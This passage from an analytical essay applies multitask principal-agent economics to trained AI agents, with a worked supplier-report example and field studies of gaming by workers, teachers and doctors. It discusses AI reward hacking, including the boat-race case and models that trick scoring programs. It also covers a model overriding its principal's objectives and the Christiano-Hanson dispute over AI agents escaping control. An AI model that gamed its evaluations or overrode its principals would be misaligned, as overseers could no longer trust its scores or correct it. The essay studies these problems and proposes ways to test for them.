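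The angle also has limits. In *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics*, Schnedler (2006) proves that a measure perfectly aligned with value beats every equally responsive alternative only if all tasks are equally difficult and do not affect each other. In Budde's example, only one of two actions has value, but each makes the other easier. A noisy measure that rewards both equally then beats an undistorted one with the same signal-to-noise ratio if the agent is sufficiently risk-averse ($r>2$ in his units). He proposes comparing the effort that the measure induces with the ideal effort, instead of comparing the measure with value.

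In the worked example, when contrary evidence is worth 2, the arrows are $(1,2)$ for value and $(1,0)$ for the measure. The plain formula, which assumes that the tasks do not compete, gives a share of 20 percent. Budde's version takes the analyst's costs into account and gives zero. This matches the table, where no positive reward for sourcing improved on fixed pay.

### More measures or a different agent

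Using several measures together may avoid the distortion that one measure causes. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, calls a set of measures "balanced" if the agent cannot change one measure without also changing another measure or the principal's benefit. With a balanced set and a risk-neutral agent, some linear contract achieves the best possible effort. That contract may need negative weights, such as a deduction for padding that offsets the reward for citations.

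This result is encouraging for anyone who writes a rubric, but it requires every measure in the set to be verifiable. Budde shows that if a balanced set has no redundant members, and the contract has to leave one out because nobody can verify it, no explicit contract can bring about the best effort. The supplier report has this gap. Ten more criteria for figures, formatting and named competitors will not close it if searching for contrary evidence doesn't affect the score on any of them.

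The manager can also choose a different analyst. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) starts from the result that good contracts put more weight on what the principal measures well, which leads the agent, in this paper a manager, to allocate too many resources there. Raising the reward for what is measured badly would only encourage more gaming, so the paper instead considers which manager to select. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) similarly argue in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* that investors may do best to appoint someone biased towards the activity they measure worse, even if an unbiased candidate is available.

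The strong reward for sourcing that wasted effort with the first analyst is right for one who personally cares about contrary evidence. In the worked example, if he values each unit of contrary evidence at 2, a reward of 1 for sourcing leads him to do one unit of sourcing and three of searching for contrary evidence. The manager would have chosen the same plan if she could measure everything. On a fixed fee, he would pursue contrary evidence so eagerly that he would do no sourcing.

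## Which results carry over from paid workers to trained AI systems

Every result so far concerns an analyst who works for money and can turn the job down, and neither is true of an AI agent. The multitask problem still applies, because it requires only an agent that responds to a score and has limited resources. The advice to weaken the incentive applies less directly.

| The theory assumes that | With a human analyst | With an AI agent |
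|---|---|---|
| The agent wants pay | He works for a fee and can refuse the job | Training has already shaped what it tends to do, and the manager pays its supplier |
| The agent dislikes effort | Each further hour costs him more | Compute is limited, and the supplier bears its cost |
| The principal knows what the agent can do | She can list most ways of writing a report | Training may find ways that nobody listed |
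| Someone enforces the terms | A court, or the loss of future work | The training algorithm, until training ends |
| The agent is no more capable than the principal | Roughly true | Doubtful, and more so with each generation of systems |

### What replaces pay and effort

In the linear model, the analyst weighs the effort of another hour of sourcing against the pay it brings. An AI agent writing the report need not make any such comparison. It was scored earlier, during training, and need not know about the score or want it. For the agent, incentive strength means how strongly training pushed it towards high scores.

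If the manager drops the analyst's bonus, the analyst may well return to his old habits, but an agent trained to produce well-sourced figures will keep producing them for every customer. Training can also change unrelated behaviour. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also suggested that a user who had trouble with a spouse hire an assassin.

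A flat fee also has no exact equivalent for an AI agent. It worked for the human analyst because he did some of both tasks without a reward for either. The closest option for an AI agent is to leave sourcing out of the training reward and rely on what the rest of its training has taught it. If the agent hasn't learned to look for bad news about parts makers, the argument for fixed pay fails.

Hadfield and Koh observe that most people dislike work, whereas designers can "ostensibly" give AI agents reward functions that prevent shirking. If that worked, there would be no need to monitor effort, but the multitask problem would remain because it doesn't depend on laziness. An agent that can read only 200 pages will read fewer court records if it reads more balance sheets.

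The company that supplies the AI system has the same reason to limit effort as a paid worker, because at a fixed price per report, each additional search reduces its profit. The theory of paid agents therefore applies almost unchanged to the manager's dealings with the supplier. The supplier, in turn, faces its own delegation problem when it trains the system.

The risk premium is easy to drop, since nobody has to compensate an AI agent for an uncertain score, and the argument for weak incentives holds without risk. The assumption of stable preferences is harder to drop because the formula for the analyst's certainty equivalent depends on it. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which language models behaved as if they maximised expected utility, but also later work that disputes whether their preferences are stable.

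Researchers also disagree about where the conflict of interest comes from. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues wrote in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that agents in economics have desires of their own, while misalignment in AI arises entirely because the principal knows something about the correct reward that the agent doesn't. If designers could write that reward down, they could program it in. This account fits an agent that plans directly to maximize the reward it is given. A language model acquires its tendencies from human text and several rounds of training, so even training with a perfect reward might not produce an agent that pursues it.

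### Unlisted actions and missing enforcers

The linear model starts from a list of tasks, but a trained system may find a behavior that isn't on the list. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. It learned to spin in circles around the targets that gave points and never finished the race. In the earlier model of padding, the manager could lower the reward because she knew how easily the analyst could inflate his score, but she can't make that adjustment for a trick nobody has thought of.

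Training enforces incentives more reliably than a court enforces a contract, because it applies the score every time and allows no appeal. Once training ends, nobody enforces anything against the agent itself. Hadfield and Koh explain that an AI agent that could be sued would need assets in its own name for a court to seize. The alternative is to register each agent to a person or company responsible for it, but few legal systems hold a party liable for actions it could neither foresee nor control.

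### Terms that nobody wrote down

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room to show how much law and custom add to a contract. When a vase of water stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't take vases into account. A human mover walks around the vase, even though his contract doesn't cover vases either. If he broke it, he would expect to pay for it, lose the job or get a bad reputation, and he would probably feel guilty.

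Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need this kind of outside support. The agent has to predict what the community around it would condemn, and count that condemnation as a loss. They think a complete list of norms would be as impossible to write as a complete contract, because what people would condemn depends on the circumstances. For example, nobody would care about the vase if the boxes contained equipment for trauma patients, but people might care a lot if the vase were sacred.

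Language models have made the prediction much easier since 2018. A current assistant will readily agree that a report on a parts maker should mention a serious lawsuit. But it can know this norm without counting the omission as a loss, and it can still leave the lawsuit out if its training never penalised such omissions.

The law of agency has long dealt with vague instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares the doctrine of implied authority, which covers what an agent may do beyond its express instructions, with value alignment in AI. It also finds that computer science has paid too little attention to loyalty and to the third parties an agent deals with. Loyalty matters for the report because the supplier might also sell its services to the parts maker, and third parties matter because a false claim about unpaid debts would hurt the parts maker as well as the manager.

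Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also apply the multitask result to AI. It is easier to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly than for accommodating other drivers, so they suggest that the best reward for speed may be weaker than the designer could make it. They argue this by analogy and don't derive it for a trained system. Whether it holds for such a system depends on how a weaker reward affects it.

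### When the reward leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot that has no concern of its own for anything its reward leaves out. The state of the world $s$ has $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. A resource constraint, $C(s)\le 0$, prevents the attributes from all rising without limit. The reward depends on only $J<L$ of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the reward as far as possible.

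Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, so the process would not have settled.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, and the reward covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose each rewarded attribute starts at 1 and each omitted one at 7, for a utility of 16, and none can fall below zero. If the robot shifts resources evenly from the omitted attributes to the rewarded ones, utility peaks at 20, when all four equal 5. The robot continues until the rewarded attributes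 reach about 7.1 and the others reach zero. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start, although anyone who checked before the peak would have seen reward and utility rise together.

Changing the size of the reward, for example by halving it, doesn't change the robot's best plan, because the robot has nothing to weigh the reward against. The analyst weighed his bonus against the effort required, so a smaller bonus changed what he did. The designers can weaken this robot's incentive only by reducing optimisation, either by stopping it earlier or by limiting how far the robot may change things. However, developers often penalise a model in training for moving too far from its starting point, and with such a penalty the size of the reward matters again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that the person can gain by revising the reward at regular intervals.

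Their second theorem gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete reward eventually pushes utility below any given level. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that much utility must be closed and bounded, which roughly means that extreme amounts of one attribute can't make up for the loss of another. An attribute omitted from the reward must also be able to fall far enough. In the supplier report, the amount of searching for contrary evidence can't fall below zero, so the harm is limited to what the manufacturer stakes on the recommendation.

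### A multitask model with an AI agent

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot cares about nothing outside its reward. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's ideas to an agent that partly shares the principal's aims. The work has $N$ qualities. The agent puts effort $e_i$ into quality $i$ and produces $g_i(e_i)$ of it, with diminishing returns, and its total effort can't exceed a budget $B$, which stands for compute. The principal values the result at $\sum_i w_i g_i(e_i)$, where the $w_i$ are her true weights. The evaluation covers only the first $K$ qualities and gives them reward weights $r_i$. The agent acts as if it maximised $\sum_i \tilde w_i g_i(e_i)$, with

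$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if } i\le K\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if } i>K\end{cases}$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent relies on the reward rather than the principal's aims. Wang and Huang would estimate it by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation. They don't claim that the agent literally maximises anything.

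The main result is that the agent puts too little effort into every uncovered quality. The proof uses the index $D_i=\tilde w_i/w_i$, the weight the agent gives a quality divided by the weight it should give. The index is $1-\lambda$ for an uncovered quality and always higher for a covered one. The agent divides its budget so that $\tilde w_i g_i'(e_i)$ equals the same number $\mu$ for every quality. In the ideal plan, $w_i g_i'(e_i)$ equals another number $\mu_0$ for every quality. Since returns diminish, a quality gets less than its ideal effort exactly when $D_i<\mu/\mu_0$.

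Now suppose that an uncovered quality received at least its ideal effort. Its index would be at least $\mu/\mu_0$. Every covered quality has a higher index, so each of those would receive more than its ideal effort, and the total would exceed the budget. The uncovered quality must therefore fall short. (This assumes that every quality gets some effort in both plans. Otherwise an uncovered quality may get none in either.)

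The result is sound, and it applies to the manager's report if the supplier never scored the search for contrary evidence. Wang and Huang go on to claim that when all qualities have the same production function, a covered quality gets too much effort exactly when its index exceeds 1, that is, when $r_i>w_i$. This is false. Suppose that quality is the square root of effort, the budget is 3 and $\lambda=0.5$:

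| Quality | True weight | Reward weight | Index | Ideal effort | Actual effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 1 | not covered | 0.5 | 1 | 0.07 |

Quality 1 loses about two thirds of its ideal effort even though the evaluation overvalues it, because the evaluation overvalues quality 2 by much more. A quality loses effort when its index is below $\mu/\mu_0$, which is 1.87 here. An undervalued quality can also receive too much effort. With reward weights of 0.8 and 0.2, quality 1 has an index of only 0.9 but receives 1.71 units.

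Wang and Huang want developers to compute the index before deployment and use it to predict which qualities an agent will overdo. They explain sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as a case where the index for user satisfaction is too high. In the square-root example, the index correctly ranks qualities by the ratio of the agent's effort to the ideal effort. But one quality's index alone isn't enough to tell whether the agent will overdo that quality.

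Wang and Huang also put too much weight on the number of scores. They argue that a single overall score, however sophisticated the grader, gives the agent only one dimension of feedback and so leaves almost all of quality outside its control. But a single score of $\sum_i w_i q_i$, where $q_i=g_i(e_i)$, would equal the principal's own valuation, and an agent that maximised it would choose the ideal plan. A score that covers every quality can still lead to the wrong plan. If the evaluation in the table also covered quality 3, with the correct weight of 1, the efforts would be 0.32, 2.41 and 0.27. The score has to rise with each quality in the right proportion, which the cosine in Gibbons's formula measures. Wang and Huang make this mistake because their axiom allows any compression of many qualities into fewer numbers, while in their formula they assume that the compression only deletes some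 of them.

The same problem weakens their claim that reward hacking gets worse without bound as agents acquire tools. Each pair of tools can interact, so 20 tools would create at least 115 qualities to check if half the pairs matter. Evaluation budgets seldom grow that fast, so the fraction of qualities they cover shrinks towards zero. But that fraction gives a trivial interaction the same weight as a missed lawsuit, and their main result doesn't establish that losses rise as the fraction shrinks.

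The manager also can't use the model to decide how strongly to reward sourcing, because it omits the benefit of training on a reward. The budget is fixed, and apart from the reward the agent already weighs all qualities as she would, so the reward can only do harm or make no difference. In the table's example, halving both reward weights raises the total value from 2.46 to 2.66, and reducing them to zero gives the ideal 3. Holmstrom and Milgrom's principal pays to get more work, and a supplier trains on a reward partly to make the agent able to do the job.

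### The dispute over agency rents

Standard models assume that both parties reason perfectly, but AI agents may become much more capable than the people they work for. Economists and AI researchers have argued about whether this would make delegation worse in terms of *agency rent*, which is what an agent gains, beyond the least it would accept, because nobody can fully monitor it.

The argument began with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects machine learning to be much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than at pursuing what people want. In his scenario, companies and governments would optimise such proxies until people gradually lost control of society's direction, and some systems might come to seek influence for its own sake. The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, objected that this doesn't fit the large literature on agency problems.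 He argued that rents and losses probably grow roughly in line with the activity, so a principal who gets twice as much done loses about twice as much and still comes out ahead. Economists have found many things that make agency harder, including hidden actions, noisy outcomes and agents who can easily coordinate, but not that smarter agents are worse. Their models usually contain perfectly rational agents and yield modest rents. Hanson also doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch would do better with stupid advisers. He thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different has to make the case.

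Christiano replied that these models also make the principal perfectly rational. He argued that an agent who is cleverer than the principal resembles one with private information, which is a standard source of agency costs. He added that the child monarch suffers when the neighbouring king gets smarter advisers, because the child must then leave more decisions to advisers to keep up. He was also more concerned about people's declining influence over the future than about unusually high rents. Hanson answered that only some private information causes trouble, such as information about the agent's ability or effort, and that smarter agents need not have more of it. He said the models he knew of with limited principals and perfectly rational agents did not produce huge rents.

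Stuart Armstrong argues in *And the AI would have got away with it too if...* that economists study settings where institutions punish flagrant betrayal, and that powerful AI agents might escape such punishment. His examples include two child kings. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The main administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, deposed its ten-year-old king after 36 days. A commenter objected that a list of deposed children proves little without a comparison with adult rulers, whose advisers have also often deposed them.

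In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson concluded that the literature is of little help in judging either position. The models are brittle, so a result for one relationship may not hold for a slightly different one. Despite a long search and conversations with contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Most models also assume the principal knows everything the agent could do, which rules out a catastrophic action that nobody foresaw. A few models assume the principal lacks this knowledge, but their conclusions follow almost directly from that assumption. Carlier and Davidson were more hopeful about new models of the size of rents. Difficult monitoring would tend to raise AI agents' rents, while competition between easily copied agents would lower them.

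Hanson did not find this objection convincing. He wrote that one can complain about unproven assumptions in any theory, and that real agency relationships are full of things the principal doesn't know. If this ignorance made the standard models miss a large share of real problems, he argued, economists would have had every opportunity to improve them. He also pointed out that people find the supply and demand model useful even though its conclusions follow quite directly from its assumptions.

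He is right that brittle models don't support pessimism, but they don't support his optimism either, and two papers are too little evidence for confidence about principals who are weaker than their agents. The standard models assume a perfectly rational principal who understands the arrangement and can always refuse it, so she never expects to do worse by delegating, whatever the agent is like.

Rents are also an awkward measure of what can go wrong with AI. An agent that can't refuse work has no obvious minimum pay it would accept, and the money goes to its supplier. If the agent misses a lawsuit and the parts maker collapses, the manufacturer may lose months of production even though no one gained from the omission.

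Later work has partly met Hanson's demand for a concrete model. In a 2023 comment on Hanson's post, Phelps and Ranson reported that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple shopping task. This is evidence of conflict, but we can learn little from it about whether conflict grows with capability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) addresses capability directly, though it does not refer to this dispute. Its agent receives a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes and approximates what the designer wants. An agent that acts at random, like an untrained robot that falls over, does little good or harm. An extremely capable agent searches a vast range of strategies and may find one that scores well but is disastrous. Marklund and colleagues argue that preventing this through the reward alone would require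 the designer to supply an impractical amount of information about her preferences. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

In this model, greater capability can make the principal much worse off, a result Hanson had not found in the agency literature. But the designer sets the reward once and does nothing more, and the agent knows its environment. Wang and Huang conjecture, with only a partial proof, that capability can also hurt the principal in another way, because an agent above some capability threshold would gain from making its work harder to evaluate.

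How much of this applies depends on what the principal can still do after she delegates. If the manager suspects that something is wrong, she can throw the report away, order another or ask a human analyst, so her position is fairly close to that of the principal in Hanson's models. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that maintains the software of an energy grid, where the damage may come before anyone can step in.

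## What happens to unmeasured quality in people and in AI systems

If sourcing and the search for contrary evidence compete for the same effort, the multitask model predicts that rewarding sourcing will reduce that search. Economists have found this kind of loss in some studies of factories, schools and doctors' surgeries. In others, the unrewarded part of the job held steady or even improved. The evidence on AI systems is newer and harder to interpret, because much of it comes from studies that found disappointing work alongside a good score but did not vary the reward.

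Work can score well and still be poor for at least three reasons. The agent may have diverted effort from the unrewarded part of the job to the rewarded part. It may be unable to do the unrewarded part, whatever the reward. Or the measure may be faulty, so that the score improves while the work doesn't. The manager needs to know which reason applies before she changes anything. If her agent misses a lawsuit because training pushed it towards citations, a weaker reward for citations may help. If it can't tell a serious lawsuit from a trivial one, weakening that reward will only lose her some citations.

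### Factory workers who thought nobody checked

The clearest evidence of diverted effort comes from five clock and electronics factories in Fujian, China. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) studied 126 workers who did simple jobs such as packing clocks or fitting small parts into them. The factories counted each worker's output, but they inspected at most 5 percent of the products and didn't record who had made those, so workers who hurried had little reason to worry about being caught. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and traced each defect to a worker.

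After a few hours of normal work, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. In the next round the two groups swapped. The bonus added about 40 percent to base pay. Compared with the encouraging letter, it raised hourly output by 16.2 percent and the defect rate by 72.4 percent.

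The second figure is less reliable than it looks. About a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, and since zero has no logarithm, the researchers added one ten-millionth to every defect rate before taking logs. This makes the difference between no defects and a rate of 1 percent so large that an effect of about the reported size would appear if only six hours in every hundred changed from one to the other. Hong and colleagues say that their results also hold with a different constant and with the untransformed rate. The plain averages give a better sense of scale. The defect rate was 0.9 percent in the first hours, 1.2 percent with the encouraging letter and 1.6 percent with the bonus. Output net of defects still went up, so a factory that could repair defects cheaply would have gained from the bonus.

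Lack of ability can't explain the extra defects, because the same people had made fewer of them before the bonus. Their quality also recovered. In the regressions, workers who had the bonus first did not make significantly more defects in the following round than at the start. Even if nobody can work much faster without making mistakes, a worker who could go slowly and carefully, but goes fast because speed pays, has diverted effort in the theory's sense. Hong and colleagues argue that people can work faster without making more mistakes, because the encouraging letter raised output by 9 percent with no significant rise in defects once they compared each worker with his or her own record. This evidence is only partly convincing, since the bonus sped people up by about 25 percent.

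The loss depended on how the factory normally paid. Where workers earned a fixed hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0 percent and the defect rate by 97.0 percent. Where they already earned a piece rate, output rose by only 3.7 percent and defects did not rise significantly. Hong and colleagues (2018) kept this result in the published version. They suggest that people on piece rates were already working close to their limit.

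These results don't show that piece rates protect quality. Among the workers on fixed wages, each extra 1 percent of output came with about 2.2 percent more defects. At that rate, a 3.7 percent rise in output would add about 8 percent to the defect rate, which could easily go undetected in a study of this size. The workers on piece rates may also have become less careful long before the study. The factories, not the researchers, had decided who earned which kind of wage, and the tasks also differed.

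### Why quality often holds up

Many earlier field studies found little or no loss of quality under piece rates. Hong and colleagues think this is because the workers knew someone could see the quality of their work, even though nobody paid them for quality. In Lazear's study of car windscreen installers, for example, workers had to redo faulty installations at their own cost. Hossain and List ran an experiment in one of the same Chinese factories, on tasks whose quality the managers could see, and found no sign that a bonus for quantity reduced quality.

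Chetty, Saez and Sándor found both patterns within one job. They paid referees at an economics journal to submit their reports before the deadline. The reports came in faster. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, were as good as before, but their comments to the authors, who did not, became slightly shorter.

This fits the distinction between quality that the principal can see but not prove and quality that she can't see at all. Referees and factory workers expect to deal with the same editor or manager again, so they care what that person sees even when it doesn't affect their pay. This suggests that rewarding a human analyst for sourcing poses little risk to the report's relevance and clarity, but more to the search for contrary evidence.

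Paying for quantity can even go together with better quality. In *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015) set out to reconcile the mixed evidence, and in an earlier version of the paper they found higher quality under a piece rate than under a flat wage. Workers may have taken the piece rate as a sign that their employer was watching closely, which would fit the title. If so, the piece rate worked partly as a threat of inspection, and the effect might fade once workers learned that no inspection was coming.

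Another explanation, besides monitoring, is that rewarded and unrewarded tasks can complement each other. The best evidence for this comes from teachers. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, ran a randomised trial in government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. It covered 500 schools and about 55,000 pupils, according to a Marginal Revolution blog post on an early version of the paper (*Teacher Performance Pay*, 2009). After two years, pupils whose teachers received bonuses for their pupils' test results were ahead of those in the comparison schools by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language.

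The pupils did better on conceptual questions as well as mechanical ones, although opponents of test-based pay would have predicted drilling. Muralidharan and Sundararaman also found gains in subjects that carried no bonus. A child who reads and calculates better probably learns more from a science lesson, even if the science teaching doesn't change. The reward then improves the unmeasured result without anyone working harder on it. In the supplier report, the equivalent would be an agent that learns to read annual reports carefully because it needs the figures, and so notices the note about the lawsuit.

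The Indian trial shows that leaving part of a job unrewarded doesn't necessarily lead to a loss. This is consistent with the multitask model, which allows for both cases.

### Teachers who changed the answers

Test-based incentives had an uglier effect in Chicago. Until 1996, the city's schools used an annual standardised test mainly to tell parents and teachers how children were doing. Then the city began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. If a school kept failing, the city could close it and dismiss or reassign all its staff. Children in some grades also needed a minimum score to move up a grade.

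In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) analysed every pupil's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000. They looked for classes where scores jumped one year but rose little the next, and where many pupils gave the same unlikely string of answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year.

Teachers cheated more when the stakes were higher. On a stricter definition, 1.1 percent of class tests counted as cheating. For a class whose past results were one standard deviation below average, the probation policy added about 0.43 percentage points to that rate, and the rule on moving up added about 0.65. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change, as one would expect, since few of them were in danger under either rule. Opportunity also mattered, as teachers who gave the test to their own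 pupils were about 50 percent more likely to cheat.

In 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt retest more than 100 classes a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that made cheating impossible. The classes they most suspected of cheating had gained 28.8 points in reading since the year before, about twice the city average, but the retest reduced that gain to 12.6 points. Another group of classes, which had made large gains without suspicious patterns in the answers, gained 20.6 points on the official test and 21.1 on the retest.

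These results show that the measure was faulty, but by themselves they reveal little about whether teachers diverted effort. Filling in the right answers takes a teacher very little time, so it need not take any away from history or music. It does harm because the score no longer reflects what the children know. However, Jacob and Levitt cite other research that found Chicago schools shifting attention away from untested subjects, so the same incentives may well have caused both problems.

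The retest is a useful model for checking AI systems. It separated real gains from false ones without anyone having to catch a teacher cheating, and it also cleared good teachers of suspicion.

### Doctors paid for some kinds of care

In 2004, the United Kingdom began tying up to 25 percent of family doctors' income to a long list of targets. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, followed 148 English practices and 653,500 of their patients. The researchers chose 42 activities, 23 of which the scheme rewarded. For each of the 42, they projected the trend from the three years before 2003 and compared it with what the practices did.

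In the first year of the scheme, 22 of the 23 rewarded activities rose above their projections, while the unrewarded activities as a whole stayed on trend. By the third year, both groups of unrewarded activities had fallen significantly below their projections. The shortfall was 5.6 percentage points for unrewarded tests and measurements, such as a cholesterol test for patients with poor circulation in the legs. Care was still improving, but more slowly than before.

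Doran and colleagues suggest that practices may have concentrated on the patients who earned them money. Such diverted effort is plausible, but the study can't establish it. The scheme started everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group, and the result depends on the assumption that the old trends would have continued. There is some reason to doubt that assumption, because six of the 23 rewarded activities were also significantly below their projections by the third year, and lack of payment can't explain those shortfalls.

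Part of the early success may also reflect a faulty measure. Five of the six largest jumps, some above 30 percentage points, were in recording whether a patient smoked. Doctors may have started asking more patients, or they may only have started writing down answers they were already getting. The improvement then levelled off. Most practices had passed the thresholds for full payment in the first year, so, like workers who have met a quota, they had no financial reason to go further.

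The timing is probably the most useful lesson for anyone who tests an AI system, because a researcher who had stopped after one year would have reported large benefits and no harm.

### AI systems that score well

The best AI evidence on diverted effort comes from experiments in which Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on rubrics. With a weak grader, the problem was largely faulty measurement, since stronger graders rejected much of what the weak one newly credited. With a strong grader, the score remained fairly accurate, but on most of the medical prompts, judges who couldn't see the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers.

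The untrained model serves as a baseline here, as the factory workers' first hours did. Those judges rated its answers as better, so the decline wasn't due to the lack of an ability the model had never had. But while the workers' quality recovered when the bonus ended, a trained model can't return to its earlier state unless the developer goes back to a saved copy. The training may therefore have damaged an ability, whereas a bonus would only have redirected a worker's effort. Mahmoud and colleagues also did not vary the weight on any criterion, so diverted effort is the most likely explanation but hasn't been demonstrated.

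METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on whether it counted cheating as success, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

When a model tricks the scoring program, it isn't right to count the run as either a success or a failure. Counting it as a success includes tasks in the time horizon that the model may be unable to do, while counting it as a failure leaves out tasks the model might have done honestly if the trick hadn't been available. Chicago's solution of closing the loophole and testing again would help here too. Comparing the two results on the same tasks would show how much of the original score was real, but not whether the model had neglected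 anything outside the test.

In research, it is easy to check whether a program runs but very hard to check whether an experiment answers the question, which only an expert can judge. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 two questions from unpublished work intended for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected the results for both questions. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

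This pattern could arise because training rewarded working code and neglected scientific judgement, or because the agents are good at programming and not yet good at research. A student can program well before she can judge which experiments are worth running, and we wouldn't attribute that gap to diverted effort. Running a second developer's model doesn't show which explanation is right, because both companies probably reward working code. Lack of ability is the simpler explanation, and Kirgis and colleagues studied only two cases and did not vary the training reward.

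Evidence from ordinary software work is even further from a test of the theory. According to an article that MIT Sloan published in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. Programmers and their tools could be producing what is easy to count, as the multitask model predicts, but there are other possible explanations. A release also needs design, review and testing, which AI may speed up much less than writing code. People who work with AI may also make more and smaller changes, which would inflate the measure of coding activity. Downloads depend on how much new software people want. It also isn't clear that anybody rewarded coding activity, and without a reward the model gives no reason for effort to shift towards it.

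### A test that separates the explanations

Telling these explanations apart requires holding the model fixed, varying the weight on the rewarded part of the work, and measuring the unrewarded part. Hong and colleagues did roughly this with people. An AI supplier can run a better-controlled version because it can start from identical copies of the model.

Suppose the supplier wants to know whether rewarding sourcing makes its agent neglect contrary evidence. It trains several copies of one saved model on the same practice tasks for the same length of time, changing only the weight on sourcing in the reward, say 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. Each copy then writes reports on the same new set of companies. The supplier has planted evidence of one serious lawsuit among each company's ordinary documents, and it counts how many reports mention the lawsuit. This count must play no part in the training reward,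 and the agent should not be able to tell from the planted documents that it is being tested.

As in the model of the content-recommending website, an agent that cares only about its reward behaves the same whether the designer doubles or halves that reward. Changing the reward's weight across the copies therefore affects behavior only if the training also includes something that stays constant, such as a separate reward for general helpfulness or a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

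The explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation | Lawsuits reported as the weight on sourcing rises | Lawsuits reported if training rewards them directly | Fresh check of the sourcing by someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted effort | Fewer | More, probably with less sourcing | Confirms the better score |
| Lack of ability | Few at every weight | Still few | Confirms the better score |
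| Faulty measure of sourcing | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Finds less improvement than the score |

More than one explanation can be true at once, and the results of the direct reward in the third column need careful interpretation. If the agent still misses the lawsuits after training on them, it probably can't find them, at least with that amount of training. If it now finds them, it may have had the ability before, or the training may have taught it. Comparing it with the starting model helps to tell which. Suppose the starting model reported 60 of 100 planted lawsuits, while the copy with the highest weight on sourcing reports 35. Then the ability was there at the start, and the reward for sourcing caused the drop.

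The supplier can also change how much work the agent may do. If an agent skips court records because balance sheets use up its 200-page limit, it should report more lawsuits when the limit is raised to 400. The higher limit will help little if the agent reads the court records but misunderstands them. Wang and Huang propose a related check, which is to vary the agent's computing budget and how much of it each kind of work uses, and see whether the agent's choices are consistent enough to describe as the pursuit of any single objective. If they aren't, a model of effort moving between tasks may be the wrong description of the agent.

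A supplier testing for this trade-off should start from a model saved before heavy training on citations and include zero among the reward weights it tests. The factory workers on piece rates barely responded to a further bonus, and a model already heavily trained on citations may respond just as little. A supplier that only adds more of the same reward could therefore conclude that there is no trade-off when most of the loss has already happened. It should also measure at several points during training because, as with the British doctors, the harm may appear well after the benefit.

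For the test to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 50 percent in the share of lawsuits reported, the supplier needs nearly 400 reports from each copy. It also needs several training runs at each weight, because two runs with identical settings can produce somewhat different models, and reports from a single run can't show that variation, however many there are.

If the result is diverted effort, the supplier can also estimate the exchange rate between the two tasks by comparing how much contrary evidence the agent loses with how much sourcing it gains. The formula for the best reward requires this rate, and nobody can work it out by reading finished reports.

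The manager can't retrain the agent, but she can test her instructions on a company she already knows well. She can order some reports with a strict demand for citations and some without it, then compare how much of the known bad news appears in each set. If more appears without the demand, she should relax it. If both sets omit just as much, the cause may still be the agent's training, which her instructions don't change.

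## Splitting the job and limiting what the agent may do

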